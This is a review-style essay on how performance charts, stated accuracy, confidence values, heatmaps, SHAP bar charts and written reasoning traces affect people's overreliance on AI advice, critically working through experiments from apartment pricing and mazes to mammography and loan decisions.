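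Participants then saw their display again and answered questions about how the price would change if one feature changed by a certain amount. This time the order reversed, and people with the full set of curves gave the most accurate answers while people with the simple bars gave the least accurate. People with curves could read the change off the graph. The bars were quicker to read, but people using them had to multiply a weight by a difference to get the answer, and one participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math".

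The performance chart has the same weakness. It is quick to read because it leaves out so much, including which kinds of meal the AI gets wrong, and the cook has to work that out herself or decide without knowing it. If this is what Chen and colleagues mean by added complexity, a simpler chart would make the problem worse.

Abdul and colleagues did not study reliance, because nobody in their experiments received advice to accept or reject. Their participants were also unusually good with graphs. In the second experiment, only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the survey passed the opening graph-reading test, so many ordinary users might struggle with displays that these participants could read.

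### When people see how the model works

A display could lead to overreliance by taking attention away from the case at hand. This is usually called information overload, when people have more material than they can process and so miss something important. The best-known evidence for it in AI-assisted decisions comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The paper reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a model.

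The model was a linear regression, a sum in which each feature of the apartment adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Some participants saw the sum, including $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while others saw only the price. The model used either two features or eight, but every participant saw all eight features of the apartment. The apartments were chosen so that the predicted price was nearly always the same in every group. Any difference in behaviour would therefore come from how the model was presented.

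One apartment, included to test whether people would catch a mistake, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than it would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first experiment, people who saw the sum behind the price stayed closer to the excessive price than those who didn't, even though seeing how much each bathroom added should have helped them spot the error. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States, had the same result.

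The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, when participants saw the model's price from the start, but it was not significant for those who were also warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of the model probably overwhelmed people, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

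This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure load, and the amount of information doesn't seem to explain the effect. The number of features did not strongly affect how well people corrected the mistake, and the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. If a sum with two features overwhelmed people, almost any display would be too complex. It seems more likely that the sum drew their attention away from the apartment, which even a very small display can do. The effect of the warning fits this explanation just as well, because the warning directed people back to the apartment without removing anything from the screen.

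The evidence of overload is better for the ordinary apartments, where it did not increase reliance. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature sum had the most information of any group. They were the worst at guessing what the model would predict, and their own estimates were the least accurate. They also relied on the model too little, straying furthest from its price when following it would have improved their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a fresh test.

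The third experiment is the most relevant to the performance chart because participants in the meal study also answered on their own before seeing any advice. By the time the chart appeared, they had compared the two meals twice. If answering first protects people against distraction by making them look at the case, they had that protection. The reminder of people's own first price, which stayed on the screen in the third experiment, may also have pulled their final estimates towards it. Either way, the overload found in the apartment experiments is a poor explanation for overreliance in a study with this design. A cook who sees the chart and the recommendation together, before thinking about the food, would be more at risk.

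### The cost of checking

Overload is something that happens to people. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people instead choose, not always consciously, whether to check an AI's advice. They weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form that leaves out the option of ignoring the AI and doing the task alone, a person checks when

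$$q \times v > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $v$ is the value of catching a mistake and $c$ is the cost of the check. An explanation can reduce overreliance only if it lowers $c$ by enough to change the decision.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients with their calories. Checking the list took about as much effort as estimating the calories from scratch, so people had little reason to do it.

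The study used mazes of different sizes to vary the effort involved. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could catch the mistake. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance. Following a coloured line through a large maze is much quicker than solving it.

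Other participants got the same path in words, such as "left, up, right, up", and had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted. Both displays gave the same route, so the difference came from the work of tracing it from the words.

The written path is a clear case of a display that is too complex to be useful, so it also bears on the claim about performance charts. At every maze size, people who had it accepted no more wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that their chart increased reliance compared with showing only the recommendation, but the maze results don't support the idea that complexity alone would do that. People can ignore a display they find tiresome, which puts them in the same position as if they had never been shown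 it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested how low overreliance could go. In one version, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion. But this group had only 15 people, with three wrong suggestions each, and they were recruited after most of the groups they were compared with. Even if the 45 decisions were independent, the result would be compatible with a true overreliance rate of 6 percent. The blue path also comes close to labeling the AI's suggestion as wrong, which a real system could do only if it had already detected the error.

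In a further experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. As the account predicts, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. With an AI that is wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the right exit is worth 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. In a last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

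These experiments are better evidence about the difficulty of checking than about mental effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied mental effort through the size of the maze and the form of the path, but did not measure it directly in the comparisons of overreliance. They also counted any agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, which doesn't show whether the AI caused the mistake. And a maze is unusually easy to check, because a path through a wall is certainly wrong. A bad dinner recommendation has no such obvious error. For example, an explanation that praises the lentils can be entirely accurate and still support the wrong meal, if the problem is sugar in the glaze.

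Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately gave no figures for the AI's accuracy, because such figures change people's trust, so they did not test anything like a performance chart. But their account does predict how one would affect users. A chart of past results doesn't make it easier to check whether the glaze is sugary, so $c$ stays the same, but it can change the user's estimate of $q$, the chance that the AI is wrong. If the record is better than the user expected, checking seems less worthwhile, and more of the AI's occasional mistakes get through. If the record is worse, the user should check more often. Neither effect requires the chart to be confusing, and both should be stronger when the chart is easier to read.

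On this account, more detail can help. Suppose the cook must look up the ingredients of a sauce or glaze to check the AI's advice, and avoiding that effort is worth 0.3 times as much to her as getting dinner right. An overall record of 16 out of 20 puts $q$ at 0.2, so she never checks and accepts all four bad recommendations. The same record split by type of meal shows 12 out of 12 for food in plain view and 4 out of 8 for covered food. For the covered meals $q$ is 0.5, so she checks those eight and catches all four mistakes, if the ingredients always show which answer is right. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the split chart is more complex because it has twice as many bars.

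## How accuracy figures, track records and confidence values change reliance

One prediction is that a good record leads people to follow an AI more often, including when it is wrong. The simplest test is to state the AI's accuracy in one sentence and change nothing else on the screen.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested how well people could spot fake hotel reviews with and without a model's help. Participants, in groups of 80, each judged whether 20 reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine. The model, which adds up a weight for each word in a review, classified about 87 percent of the reviews correctly. Participants without any help were right 51.1 percent of the time, no better than chance. Those who saw the model's verdict were right 61.9 percent of the time, and those who were also told that the model was about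 87 percent accurate were right 74.6 percent of the time.

Most of that gain must have come from following the model more. Someone who follows a share $t$ of the verdicts, right and wrong alike, will score

$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1-t).$$

This person would have to follow 66 percent of the verdicts to score 61.9 percent and 83 percent of them to score 74.6 percent, which is a large change for one sentence to produce.

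The effect on reliance on wrong verdicts is less clear. People who saw the accuracy figure followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones, while the difference was not significant for people who saw only the verdict. Lai and Tan report that the group with the figure followed the model about as often as a group that saw a heatmap, which followed 78.7 percent of the verdicts. If the rate was the same in both groups, people with the figure followed roughly 81 percent of right verdicts and 66 percent of wrong ones. The estimate for wrong verdicts is rough, since a one-point error in the overall rate would change it by about four points. By the same arithmetic, people who saw only the verdict followed at most 66 percent of either kind. So the accuracy figure raised reliance on right advice by about 15 points or more, and it may have either raised reliance on wrong advice or left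 it unchanged.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) reports that people relied on an AI more when the screen stated any accuracy at all, even 50 percent on a choice between two options. That is no better than a coin flip, so the figure gives nobody a reason to follow the AI more. It also gives little reason to follow it less in a task like the hotel reviews, where people do no better than chance on their own. A cook who picks the better meal 65 percent of the time would choose worse by following such an AI, but it isn't clear from this finding that she would follow it.

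*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) summarises several other experiments that compared high stated accuracy with low. In a speed-dating task, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that people followed a model more when they had read that it was highly accurate on data held back from its training. The accuracy people observed during the task also affected how much they followed the model, and it could change the effect of the stated figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that higher stated accuracy raised both agreement and the share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer. Kahr and colleagues found that people estimating jail time for 20 legal cases relied more on a high-accuracy AI. The exception is He and colleagues (2023), who also studied analogies as a way to explain accuracy. In their loan task,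 stated accuracy had no significant effect on agreement or switching.

Most of these results support the first half of the prediction, that people follow an AI more when they believe its record is good. They are weaker evidence for the second half because overall agreement and switching rates combine responses to right and wrong advice, so a rise in either could be an improvement.

### Learning the record from experience

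People can also form an opinion of an AI by working with it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, says the ten correct suggestions were there to make the system credible.

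| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between mammograms that came with correct suggestions and those that came with wrong ones is very large. But every radiologist started with the same ten correct suggestions, so the comparison doesn't show how much those ten contributed. Not every wrong rating came from following the AI, either. Readers would have misjudged some of these mammograms alone, and because the scale has more than two categories, a rating can be wrong without matching the AI's suggestion. The direction of the errors is more direct evidence of influence. When the AI suggested a higher category than the correct one, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more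 than either of the other groups did.

A smaller study of brain scans did compare AI-assisted reading with unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI's marks were false alarms, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Wrong advice can therefore change readers' judgments substantially, at least among beginners. It had no such effect on very experienced readers here, but those in the mammography study still did far worse on wrong suggestions than on right ones. With so few readers at each level, this difference between the studies may not mean much.

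An AI can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them.

The mammography system's opening run of ten correct suggestions was weak evidence against an accuracy of 75 or 80 percent, since even an AI that is right 74 percent of the time would get ten out of ten about once in every 20 attempts ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). On the 40 mammograms that followed, its suggestions were right 70 percent of the time. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of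 ten, and their own skill a median of two. Anyone who believed both ratings would be sensible to follow the AI nearly every time. On this reading, the inexperienced radiologists misjudged the AI, and perhaps themselves too, and their decisions followed from those estimates.

Sánchez cautions that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients, so the study can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a hospital. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but they might also be harder to catch, because the radiologist would know the system had an even better record.

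None of these radiologists saw a chart of the AI's performance, so their errors did not depend on one. A cook whose AI has been right about ten ordinary plates in a row could be in much the same frame of mind when she gets to the glazed chicken, even if her screen shows only the recommendation.

### Confidence in the case at hand

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output as one remedy. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, these probabilities could in principle help the cook follow the AI on the baked fish and doubt it on the stew.

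Cau and Spano cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which participants predicted people's incomes with advice from an AI. Participants followed the AI more often when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that the confidence values made their predictions more accurate.

Cau and Spano's experiment had 288 participants, who each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group worked without an AI. The other five saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy of 83 percent, and four of those groups also saw an explanation. The odds that a participant agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high (68 to 85 percent) as when it was low (9 to 43 percent). The explanations did not significantly change this effect.

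Participants also rated the decisions as easier when confidence was high. This matters for the claim that performance charts increase reliance partly by adding complexity. Here the display had the same parts for every application, and people relied on the AI more for the decisions they found easier.

The selection of applications makes the result more worrying. Cau and Spano included more of the AI's mistakes than a random sample would have contained, so the AI was right on five of the eight. It was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones, so confidence was a slightly misleading guide in this experiment. Participants had some chance to notice this, because they had first practised on eight other applications with the same mix and learned the right answer after each. But eight cases are few to learn from, and the screen kept showing the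 AI's accuracy as 83 percent.

How participants said they made decisions doesn't match their behaviour very well. Those who saw explanations ranked the loan details as most important, then the explanation, and the information about the AI last. On high-confidence applications, the AI information moved up to second place. It seems that people can consider a number unimportant overall and still rely on it when it is high.

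*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a later reanalysis, combined data from 146 people in the loan experiment and 96 in one on job applications. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that the participant was right too. For people who saw a general description of the model, this corresponds to a rise from about 49 to 73 percent in the chance of being right. This is a real benefit, but more than half of the participants came from the loan experiment, so the reanalysis does not independently support that experiment's results. When the AI was wrong, the test covered only low-confidence cases, so it leaves out the case that matters most for overreliance, where the AI is confident and wrong.

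In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 radiologists, oncologists and other professionals in breast cancer care diagnosed ten ultrasound images at each of five stages. They worked alone at first, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with probabilities and other details added. Compared with images that had no confidence score, a score of 90 percent or more did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.169) or agreement (p = 0.121). These results don't support the abstract's claim that high confidence scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance. Low confidence had clearer effects, reducing both trust and agreement and making clinicians take longer.

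Rezaeian and colleagues infer overreliance from a statistically significant drop of 1.5 percentage points in diagnostic performance at high confidence. They did not separately measure how often clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses. The estimated drop at low confidence was larger, almost 9 points, but far from significant. Such different margins of error are odd for the same clinicians and suggest a misprint. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain the 1.5-point drop. The study gives stronger evidence that clinicians become cautious when the AI's confidence is low than that they rely on it too much when its confidence is high.

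People respond to confidence values, but their decisions don't reliably improve, partly because a value only matters if it crosses a threshold. A cook who is right 65 percent of the time should take the AI's advice whenever it is more than 65 percent likely to be right, so values of 70, 80 and 95 percent all call for the same decision. Seeing them helps her only if some values fall below 65 percent, or if she knows on which evenings she is more likely than usual to be right. If she accepts the AI's choice at 95 percent and rejects it at 70, her response looks reasonable, but she would do better to accept both.

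This may be one reason the confidence display did comparatively well in the meal study, where participants could compare the AI's confidence with their own, but the explanation needs to be tested separately.

The effects of confidence and accuracy figures also interact. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave people both, and Cau and Spano report that the effect of confidence depended on how much people believed the stated accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat an accuracy figure as a fact but a confidence value as only an estimate. If so, a strong overall record could make people take a low confidence value less seriously, even though confidence values are most useful when they are low.

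### The same number in different formats

All the comparisons so far vary the information users get about the AI. To test whether a display's visual form matters, an experimenter has to change how it looks while keeping the information the same, which is difficult.

Cao and colleagues asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 photographs of moles, first alone and then with advice from a neural network that was right on 12 of them. One group saw no confidence value. Another saw the network's raw confidence, such as 82 percent. A third saw a calibrated value, adjusted to match how often the network had been right, which for the same photograph might be 72 percent. The last group saw the calibrated value as a frequency. They were told on screen that in 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

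| What people saw | Right first answers abandoned for wrong advice | Did switching rise with the AI's confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence value | 8 of 18 (44%) | No |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) | No |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) | No |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) | Yes |

The rates of overreliance do not differ significantly between the four groups, but with about 20 decisions per group, each rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so only a very large difference would have shown up. Across all four groups, people abandoned a right answer in 46 of the 86 cases (53 percent) where the AI wrongly contradicted it. The published totals imply that when people were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in about 52 percent of cases. As in the meal study, people who disagreed with the AI switched about equally often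 whether it was right or wrong.

The one clear effect of the frequency format was that people who saw it switched more often when the AI was more confident, while others did not. Cao and colleagues describe the format as conveying the same information in a way that is easier to understand. But the format also adds a second number that varies more than the percentage, which could explain the effect instead. Under their formula, a confidence of 60 percent produces 60 and 36, while a confidence of 90 percent produces 90 and 81. A user who looks mainly at the last number compares 36 with 81 rather than 60 with 90. This makes the difference between doubtful and confident advice much easier to notice, even if frequencies are no more natural to read than percentages.

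Following confidence more closely did not protect people from the AI's mistakes either, because the network could be highly confident and wrong. Its raw confidence in its three wrong answers was 94, 82 and 64 percent. It was 94 percent confident when it called a cancer benign, and 86 percent of participants had recognised that cancer on their own. Those who trusted the confidence value had good reason to abandon a right answer. The format of a confidence value can help people use it, but can't warn them about a mistake that the value doesn't reflect.

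A simpler display might show categories instead of numbers. *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) compared two ways of showing a model's uncertainty in a college admissions forecasting task. Reliance depended on the task's difficulty and the model's uncertainty. Ordinal displays, which rank uncertainty as, for example, low, medium or high, were more likely to align people's use of the model with its uncertainty. This is encouraging for simple displays, but it concerns how people responded to uncertainty, and better tracking of uncertainty did not reduce errors in the skin-cancer task.

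Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared categories with numbers as ways of showing an AI's uncertainty. Their 104 participants played customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, they had to pick the right reply from eight templates. An AI ranked the templates, and the researchers told everyone that its first choice was right 80 percent of the time. One group saw a decimal number next to each template, and the other saw a coloured traffic light. For two of the emails, the right reply ranked second.

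The two groups differed on three emails, but in different directions. On one, the AI scored its first choice 0.50 and its second 0.24, and 96 percent of people were right with numbers, compared with 84 percent with lights. Markus and colleagues plausibly suggest that the lights, which were yellow and red, discouraged people from considering the second template. On another, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and 88 percent were right with lights, compared with 66 percent with numbers. In their view, people had to decide for themselves because both lights were yellow, while the numbers still showed which template scored higher. People also did better with numbers on the third email, but Markus and colleagues can't explain why.

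These differences would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, which for nine comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0056. The smallest of the three was 0.007. The paper is also inconsistent about which emails came with wrong recommendations. Because there were eight templates, a wrong reply was not necessarily the one the AI had recommended, so the results don't give a rate of overreliance. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and the average was slightly higher for the lights. Four colours or four bars may look simpler than a column of decimals without being easier to use.

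The traffic lights and decimals also carried different information. A yellow light stood for 0.50 on one email and for both 0.57 and 0.43 on another. The lights helped in some cases by hiding a difference between two scores and hurt in others by exaggerating one. Ordinal displays in general have the same problem, since grouping values into levels loses some detail. The frequency format in the skin-cancer task instead adds a number. All three comparisons therefore change the information shown as well as its visual form.

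The evidence that the content of a figure affects reliance is much stronger. Telling people that the AI is 87 percent accurate, or showing a confidence of 80 percent instead of 30, changes how often they follow it, even when the layout stays the same. In the hotel-review experiment, the figure was part of a plain sentence, so there was no picture to misread. The result for a stated accuracy of 50 percent is the main sign that a figure can raise reliance without giving people a reason to rely on the AI, and even that result depends on the number being present rather than on how it was drawn.

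Chen and colleagues compared their performance chart only with the AI's recommendation alone and with displays that carried other information, so their results can't separate the effect of the bars from the effect of the track record they show. A study could separate them by having one group read "The AI was right on 16 of the last 20 pairs of meals, and you were right on 13" and showing another group the same counts as bars. If both groups then followed the AI equally often, the bars would not explain any overreliance.

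## Whether pictures of the model's reasoning prevent overreliance

If a performance chart leads to overreliance because it leaves out the model's reasoning, people who see the reasoning should accept fewer of the model's mistakes. The meal study can't test this because its marked photographs showed only which foods the system had recognised. The apartment experiments can test it, and their results count against it. The sum shown to participants was the entire model, so no explanation could have been more faithful, but in the first two experiments people corrected a bad price less when they could see the sum.

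Few AI models are small enough to show in full on a screen, so users are more likely to see a heatmap, a bar chart of feature weights or, with a language model, a written chain of reasons. Any of these can look sensible and still misrepresent the model.

### How software makes a heatmap

Suppose the dinner model gives each photograph a score and recommends the meal with the higher one. A common method called integrated gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and fades the photograph in by small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. It averages the gradients over all the steps and multiplies the result by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline:

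$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the model's score, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the photograph and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline. The results for all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

The picture a user sees leaves out some of the information used to make it. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) mapped which pixels mattered to a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. For each pixel, they added up the absolute values for the colour channels, then divided by the 98th percentile of the values in that image. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a wrinkle that raised the estimate looks the same as one that lowered it. Dividing by a percentile from the same image gives every photograph some bright areas, even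 if nothing in it mattered much to the model.

Other methods measure other things. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used three of them on each image:

- GradCAM uses the gradients that reach the network's last convolutional layers, a late stage of processing, to find the regions that contributed most to the prediction.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image, makes a map for each copy and averages the maps.
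- ExtremalPerturb looks for a small part of the image, such as 20 percent, that is enough to keep the model's output stable when the rest is hidden.

One region can be enough to produce an output while small changes matter most in another. Two maps of the same dinner could therefore disagree even if both were calculated correctly, and a cook who sees only one map would not know that a different one was possible.

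A map can also look sensible because it reflects the photograph rather than the model. Food has edges, so a map that traces edges will seem to pick out the food whatever the network has learned. When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised a network's weights to check for this, some kinds of heatmap barely changed. A map that does change depends on the weights, but it can still misrepresent how the network used them.

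### How a feature-weight chart can mislead

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a prediction among the features that went into it. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for this case and a baseline prediction. The software adds the features one at a time and records how much the prediction changes with each addition. Since the change can depend on what is already there, it does this for every possible order and takes the average:

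$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[\,v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $v$ is the prediction from a given set of them, and $\phi_i$ is the length of the bar for feature $i$. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software usually samples the orders or uses a mathematical shortcut.

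In an invented example, two models predict how much a meal will raise someone's blood sugar. Model A predicts a rise only when the meal contains both bread and potato, while model B adds ten points for each food.

| Foods on the plate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Bread only | 40 | 50 |
| Potato only | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

For model A, the first food adds nothing and the second adds 20, whichever order they come in, so each gets an average of 10. For model B, each food adds 10 in either order, so the two models' charts for a plate with both foods are identical. A cook reading the chart would probably expect the prediction to fall to 50 without the bread roll. That is true of model B, but model A's prediction would fall to 40. The bars are correct by SHAP's definition, but she can't use them to predict what would happen if she changed the meal.

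Leaving a feature out creates another problem. Most models can't run with a missing value, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases. It may then combine foods that nobody would serve together, and the bars will partly reflect how the model handles those unrealistic meals.

Experience with models doesn't prevent such misreadings. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists misread charts of this kind too.

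### What people do with heatmaps

Chu and colleagues tested whether the quality of a heatmap affects the people who see it. Their 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw an age model's prediction, and some saw a heatmap with a short guide to reading it. The predictions all came from the same model, but the heatmaps differed by group. One group saw heatmaps of that model. Another saw heatmaps of a second model, whose training photographs had backgrounds that were brighter or darker depending on the person's age, so its heatmaps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

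| What participants saw | Average error (years) | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 10.0 | |
| Prediction only | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and a map of the same model | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and a map of the second model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Prediction from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 | |

Seeing the model's prediction made participants more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant difference. Giving the model a name helped accuracy as much as showing a map of its actual workings. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, even for photographs on which the prediction was poor. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a participant's guess and the model's prediction.

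The trust result is imprecise. Within the margin of error, the random map could have moved guesses almost a year and a half further from the prediction, which would be a sizeable effect. Participants could also reasonably ignore a bad map, because the prediction beside it still came from the better model. One participant wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people give little weight to heatmaps when they judge advice, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a faithful map showed that the model really did base its predictions on the wall.

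In two experiments by Shen and Huang, online workers who were told that an algorithm had mislabeled a photograph were less accurate at identifying the wrong label when they saw heatmaps. The workers saw the photograph with its correct label and picked the algorithm's label from five options. In one condition, they also saw five heatmaps. They were right 73 percent of the time with heatmaps and 81 percent without in the first experiment, and 63 and 73 percent in the second. The first experiment used different photographs in the two conditions but mostly the same workers, and the second used the same photographs but different workers. Since accuracy was lower with heatmaps in both experiments, neither difference is likely to be the whole explanation.

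Nearly all of the drop in the second experiment came from 112 of the 200 photographs, on which the algorithm had confused two things that look alike. Accuracy on these was 84 percent without heatmaps and 66 percent with them. Workers without heatmaps could choose the option that most resembled the object, which is a good strategy when the other four options come at random from a list of 1,000. The heatmaps may have distracted people from this strategy. On 44 photographs where the algorithm seemed to have relied on only part of the object, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps (57 percent against 52), but the difference was not significant. One would expect heatmaps to help with these photographs, since they can show which part the algorithm used.

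These workers knew from the start that the algorithm was wrong, so they did not have to detect the error. HIVE, a large user study of visual explanations by Kim and colleagues, is more relevant to overreliance. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) reports that HIVE found the explanations did not let people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### Clinicians and the facts a model leaves out

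In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a biased model. This was despite clinicians knowing far more about their cases than online workers know about a stranger's age, which might make them better placed to use an explanation.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied a chart of SHAP values. Its 23 participants, all healthcare professionals, decided whether to admit patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. The model scores each patient from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below a score of 1. For the first five invented patients, participants saw only the score and the recommendation. For the next five, they also saw bars for the features that had moved the score, and a plot of the patients whose records were used to build the model, with their scores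 and outcomes. The plot included patients who had died despite scores low enough for discharge, so the display showed some of the model's track record as well as the reasons for its score.

Participants found both pictures easy to interpret, but their trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. With so few people, only a large change would have been clear.

In each half of the study, the model wrongly recommended sending one patient home. One of these two patients needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, but the model accounts only for the severity of COVID-19, so the chart had no bar for the chemotherapy. To catch the error, a doctor had to notice what was missing from the chart, which takes the same knowledge as catching it without a chart. The cook would have the same difficulty with a model that had no information about sugar in glazes. Even a perfectly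 faithful chart would show bars only for the lentils and the chicken, and she would have to think of the sugar herself.

Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations increased overreliance for some participants but also reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. The study can't show which effect is larger, because it included only one wrong recommendation with explanations and one without. The two recommendations concerned different patients, and everyone saw them in the same order.

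### Reasons in words

Written reasons seem easier to judge than coloured pixels. Sieker and colleagues tested this with systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. Half of the time, the system received the picture in black and white, while the participants always saw it in colour. The researchers chose questions that the system answered correctly with the colour picture and incorrectly with the black-and-white one. They expected people to see from the reasons that the system had trouble with colour.

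The 80 people who saw the systems' reasons generally rated the systems as more competent than the 80 who saw only answers, regardless of how well the systems had done. Both groups rated a mixture of systems and pictures, so they had little opportunity to learn the pattern behind the errors. They also rated competence rather than deciding whether to follow advice. Still, the reasons show how misleading a fluent explanation can be. When asked about the season in a black-and-white photograph, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It could not have based its answer on green trees, because the picture it received had no colours.

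Newer language models work through a problem step by step before they answer, producing a much longer explanation called a reasoning trace. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people answer ten logic questions in the style of the US law school admission test with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5. Another saw GPT-5's answers with a short summary of its reasoning. The third saw the full trace of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose reasoning is public, and had to press a button to see its answer. The researchers chose the questions so that each model got five of the ten right.

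| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5. The summaries raised trust but did not improve scores. People with full traces did significantly worse than either of the other groups, but they had a different model and an extra button, so the length of the trace may not be the reason. The scores also don't measure how often people accepted the model's wrong answers.

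Participants also rated how confident they were in each answer. If reading the reasoning had helped them notice mistakes, they should have been less confident when they were wrong. In the answer-only and summary groups, participants rated a right answer higher than one of their own wrong answers in about 59 percent of comparisons, where chance would be 50 percent. Participants who saw full traces did so in 56 percent, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

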